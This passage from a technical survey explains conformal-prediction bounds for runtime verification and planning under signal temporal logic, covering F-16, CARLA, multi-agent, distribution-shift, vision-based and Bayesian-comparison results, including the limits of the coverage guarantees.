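Lindemann and colleagues tested their monitor in simulation with Δ = 0.05. In one test, an F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, or 200 time steps. The indirect method needed at least 3,999 calibration runs, and the researchers had 5,680. The direct method's bound covered the error in 96 of 100 test runs. Neither method approved a run that later broke the rule, but the indirect method gave lower, more cautious robustness estimates.

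In the other test, two controllers steered a car round a long bend in the CARLA simulator. Lindemann and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs for each controller, so they used only the direct method. Across two rules about staying near the centre of the lane, the bound covered the error in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, consistent with the target of 95. The monitor wrongly approved at most two runs in 100.

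### Planning among moving agents

Yu and colleagues use their bounds to control a robot among other agents. The robot's motion is known exactly, and the other agents' paths come from an unknown distribution that doesn't depend on what the robot does. The planner uses 0/1 variables for the choices in the formula, as ordinary STL planners do, but replaces each predicate with its worst case over the regions where the agents might be. With probability at least 1 − Δ, all the agents stay inside their regions for the whole run, and the plan then satisfies the whole formula. This avoids having to add up risks from separate moments.

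Replanning complicates this, because a new forecast may rule out the plan the robot is following. Yu and colleagues solve the problem in two steps. First, they score each run by its largest scaled error over every pair of a predicted time and the time at which the predictor made the forecast, so a 20-step run has 210 such pairs but one score. Second, they let the planner check each predicate against whichever forecast so far is most favourable. This is safe because, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the agents stay inside all the regions, old and new. The old plan then always remains available, so a controller that finds a plan at the start has probability at least 1 − Δ of never running out of plans.

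The simulation tests covered two tasks, each with Δ = 0.15, 500 calibration runs and 1,000 test runs. In the first, a heating system had to keep a hall within 5°C of two meeting rooms for an hour. In the second, a robot had to follow another robot past obstacles.

| Task | Runs that satisfied the rule | Average computing time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, planned once | 95.5% | 0.15 s |
| Heating, replanned at every step | 98.7% | 5.9 s |
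| Following, planned once | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Following, replanned at every step | 100% | 14.8 s |

All four results are well above the 85 per cent target, partly because a plan that works for the worst case in every region also works for many cases outside those regions. The 100 per cent result for the following task is informative only if the program used the correct rule for the distance between the robots. The printed rule has a minimum where it needs a maximum, so it would hold however far apart the robots were.

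For the heating task, Yu and colleagues also tried maximising robustness instead of minimising heating effort. When the controller planned once, this raised average robustness from 0.15 to 2.92 degrees, but the solver found no plan in 73 of the 1,000 runs. With replanning, the average computing time rose to 147 seconds.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

The 0.95 in the proof is an average over new runs and over possible sets of calibration runs. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the bound from that set may hold in more or less than 95 per cent of future runs. With 19 calibration runs, about one set in seven gives a bound that holds in fewer than 90 per cent of future runs. With 99, about one set in 40 does. To be 95 per cent confident that the bound covers at least 95 per cent of future runs, an engineer can collect 59 calibration runs and use the largest error as the bound.

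Coverage, like a predictor's calibration, is an average over scenes, so a bound with 95 per cent coverage could still fail in half of all runs through a busy junction. Calibrating separately for junctions would fix this case, but it requires at least 19 runs through junctions, and someone has to know in advance that junctions are different.

A monitor's approvals can also be wrong more often than Δ suggests. The theorem for the direct method limits how often the robustness falls below its lower bound across all runs, not among approved runs alone. If the monitor approves only 10 per cent of runs, half of those approvals could be wrong and still make up only 5 per cent of all runs, which is compatible with Δ = 0.05.

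Exchangeability fails when the weather, the city or the robot's controller changes. In the CARLA test, each controller needed its own predictor and calibration runs, because a car that steers differently leads to different prediction errors. When a robot moves among people, even changing its safety margin can break exchangeability, because people may react to its new behaviour.

### When conditions change

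One remedy is to assume a limit on how much conditions can change. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume that the old and new distributions of runs differ by at most a known amount, which they measure with an f-divergence. This is a family of measures that includes the total variation distance, η. For total variation, their correction simplifies to using Δ − η in place of Δ when choosing the position in the ranking. With Δ = 0.05, it has these effects:

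| Assumed shift, η | Position among 99 errors | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 19 |
| 0.02 | 97th | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99th | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | none | no number is enough |

If the shift could be as large as Δ, every new violation might come from a kind of run missing from the old data, so no finite bound is safe.

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated F-16 altitudes. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 in the test runs. With Δ set to 0.2 and η to 0.142, the correction moves the bound from the 1,601st to the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 errors. Of the two direct methods, only the corrected one reached the target of 80 per cent coverage. The indirect methods reached it even without the correction because they were already more conservative.

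The scores can't shift more than the runs do, so an engineer can estimate η from the scores, which are single numbers, instead of from whole trajectories. In a simulated robot-arm study, Zhao and colleagues estimated the score distributions under the old and new conditions from 800 runs each. But an engineer who has 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly. The correction is more useful before any new data exist, but then the engineer has to guess η.

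Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, acknowledge that engineers often don't know η beforehand and suggest treating it as a setting that controls caution. They extend the method to swarms of drones, using a logic that can also describe the links between drones. For example, a rule could require every drone to stay within two communication links of a drone with a working camera. The robustness of a swarm rule is still a single number, so the ranking works as before. In their example of a shift, one drone by design does not follow the swarm's control strategy.

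Another approach is to reweight the calibration runs to correct for covariate shift, in which the mix of situations changes but what happens in each situation doesn't. Suppose it rained in 20 of 100 calibration runs but will rain in half of all future runs. Each rainy run then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each dry run a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. C becomes the error below which 95 per cent of the total weight lies. Because the weights are uneven, these 100 runs provide only about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't account for conditions missing from the calibration runs, such as snow.

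*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to formulas learned from data to classify trajectories, for example as normal or anomalous. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already built conformal prediction into the training of such formulas, but assumed that conditions stay the same. With reweighting, the coverage guarantee requires the exact weights, but Wang and colleagues estimate them from each trajectory's distance to its neighbours in the old and new data, and cut off extreme values.

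Weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave nearly the same results on naval trajectories and simulated robot-arm tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they had already adjusted the formula with data from the new conditions. Their experiments therefore support retraining on new data more than reweighting.

A robot can also adjust the bound as it operates. Yu and colleagues mention this method, adaptive conformal prediction, as a way to relax their assumption that other agents ignore the robot. Suppose the target miss rate for individual forecasts is 0.05. The robot chooses the bound using a working violation probability that starts at 0.05. After each miss it lowers this value by 0.0095, which widens the bound, and after each success it raises the value by 0.0005. One miss cancels 19 successes, so the value stays within its limits only if about one forecast in 20 misses.

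This guarantee holds however conditions change, but it covers only the long-run miss rate, so the bound could hold for 19 minutes and fail throughout the twentieth. With these step sizes, the miss rate is certain to be within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts, and within 1 point after 10,000. The method also widens the margin only after a miss, which is too late if the miss causes a collision.

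### Monitoring from camera images

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to rules about the recent past, such as "the robot has had enough clearance in front for the last 16 time steps". The monitor receives only images, so it has to estimate the clearance.

One of the two designs compared, a rolling monitor, estimates seven predicate values at each moment, stores them and combines them over time. The other, a window monitor, estimates the combined values directly, such as the lowest front clearance in the last 16 steps. Joining values with "and" or "or" can't produce an error larger than the largest error in those values. One bound on the largest scaled overestimate therefore covers every formula that joins these values with "and" and "or", so an engineer can switch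 between such formulas without retraining or recalibrating.

Hoxha and colleagues also calibrate each monitor in two ways:

- Random-time calibration takes the error at one randomly chosen moment in each run. The bound then holds at a random moment of a new run with probability 0.9.
- Episode-wise calibration takes the largest error in each run. The bound then holds at every moment of a new run with probability 0.9.

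The second guarantee is much stronger, but it requires much larger margins. These results are for front clearance over 16 steps, on a simulated pedestrian crossing and on recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The margins cover only this formula; covering all the formulas together would require margins at least as large.

| Test and monitor | Random-time margin | Moments approved | Episode-wise margin | Moments approved |
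|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossing, window | 0.56 | 87.4% | 5.61 | 36.5% |
| Simulated crossing, rolling | 2.25 | 60.0% | 6.67 | 36.2% |
| Recorded driving, window | 1.91 | 85.5% | 8.78 | 40.7% |
| Recorded driving, rolling | 2.94 | 74.4% | 4.27 | 65.5% |

The robot or car obeyed the rule at almost every moment, so nearly all the missing approvals are false alarms. The window monitor is better in both tests with random-time calibration, but the rolling monitor is clearly better on the recorded driving with episode-wise calibration. According to the paper's text, the rolling monitor is also better on the simulated crossing with episode-wise calibration, but the margins in the results table don't support this. A baseline that divided the risk with the union bound needed a random-time margin of 6.68 on the simulated crossing, about 12 times the window monitor's.

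Random-time calibration can also miss many unsafe moments. One safety-critical predicate held at 96 per cent of moments in the recorded driving, and the other 4 per cent were unsafe. The window monitor approved 85 per cent of all moments, and 98.5 per cent of those approvals were correct, but the wrong ones included 32 per cent of the unsafe moments. The guarantee allows errors at up to 10 per cent of moments, so a monitor could approve every unsafe moment and still meet it. With episode-wise calibration, the window monitor made no wrong approvals for this predicate, but it approved only 52 per cent of moments.

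### Comparison with Bayesian predicates

A Bayesian predicate adapts during a run. In the earlier wind example, one calm reading reduced the drone's margin from 0.66 to 0.29 metres. The basic conformal margin is fixed before the run starts, so it is equally wide in still air and in a gale, although new readings can improve the prediction it surrounds.

The Bayesian approach also needs less data. A prior gives the drone a margin before its first flight, while conformal prediction needs at least 19 runs for Δ = 0.05, 999 for 0.001 and 999,999 for one in a million. A Gaussian model can give a one-in-a-million margin after a few readings, but that margin depends on the Gaussian's tails being accurate. With too few runs, conformal prediction gives an infinite bound, which is useless for planning but makes the lack of data obvious.

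The two methods work well together. Zhao and colleagues note that dividing each score by an estimate of the expected error makes the margin wider when the predictor is less certain. The standard deviation of a Bayesian forecast is such an estimate. Dividing by it makes the score the number of predicted standard deviations by which the prediction was too optimistic, and C replaces the Gaussian multiplier of 1.645.

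Suppose a drone flies beside a wall, half the time in calm air and half in gusts. Its model states a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in calm air and 0.3 in gusts, but the real values are twice as large. With many calibration runs and a target of 5 per cent, the methods give these margins and violation rates:

| Method | Calm air | Gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.16 m, 21% | 0.49 m, 21% |
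| Conformal, same margin everywhere | 0.77 m, under 0.01% | 0.77 m, 10% |
| Conformal, scaled by the model's standard deviation | 0.33 m, 5% | 0.99 m, 5% |

The model correctly predicts that errors are three times as large in gusts, and conformal prediction corrects its estimate of their overall size by raising the multiplier to 3.29.

The same correction can go into PrSTL's cone constraint. Let α be the vector of uncertain weights, with predicted mean μ and covariance Σ, and suppose an engineer can measure the true α after each calibration run:

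1. Give each run the score R = √((α − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(α − μ)), which is the distance between α and its predicted mean in stated standard deviations. (Weights that are known exactly are left out.)
2. Rank the scores to find C.
3. If R ≤ C in the new run, then αᵀx ≤ μᵀx + C‖Σ^(1/2)x‖ for every state x, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
4. The planner therefore requires μᵀx + C‖Σ^(1/2)x‖ < 0, which is the original cone constraint with C in place of −Φ⁻¹(ε).

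The third step holds for all states at once, so the planner can search for the best path without making the bound less reliable. If the forecast changes during the run, taking the largest R over all the time steps gives a guarantee for the whole run. These guarantees require a wider margin. For a correct Gaussian forecast with two uncertain weights, C is about 2.45 even for a single time step, compared with 1.645 in PrSTL.

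Scaling the margin by the model's predicted standard deviation helps only if that standard deviation is larger where the model's errors are larger. If the model outputs the same standard deviation at a blind corner as on an open road, the margin will be too small at the corner and too large on the road.
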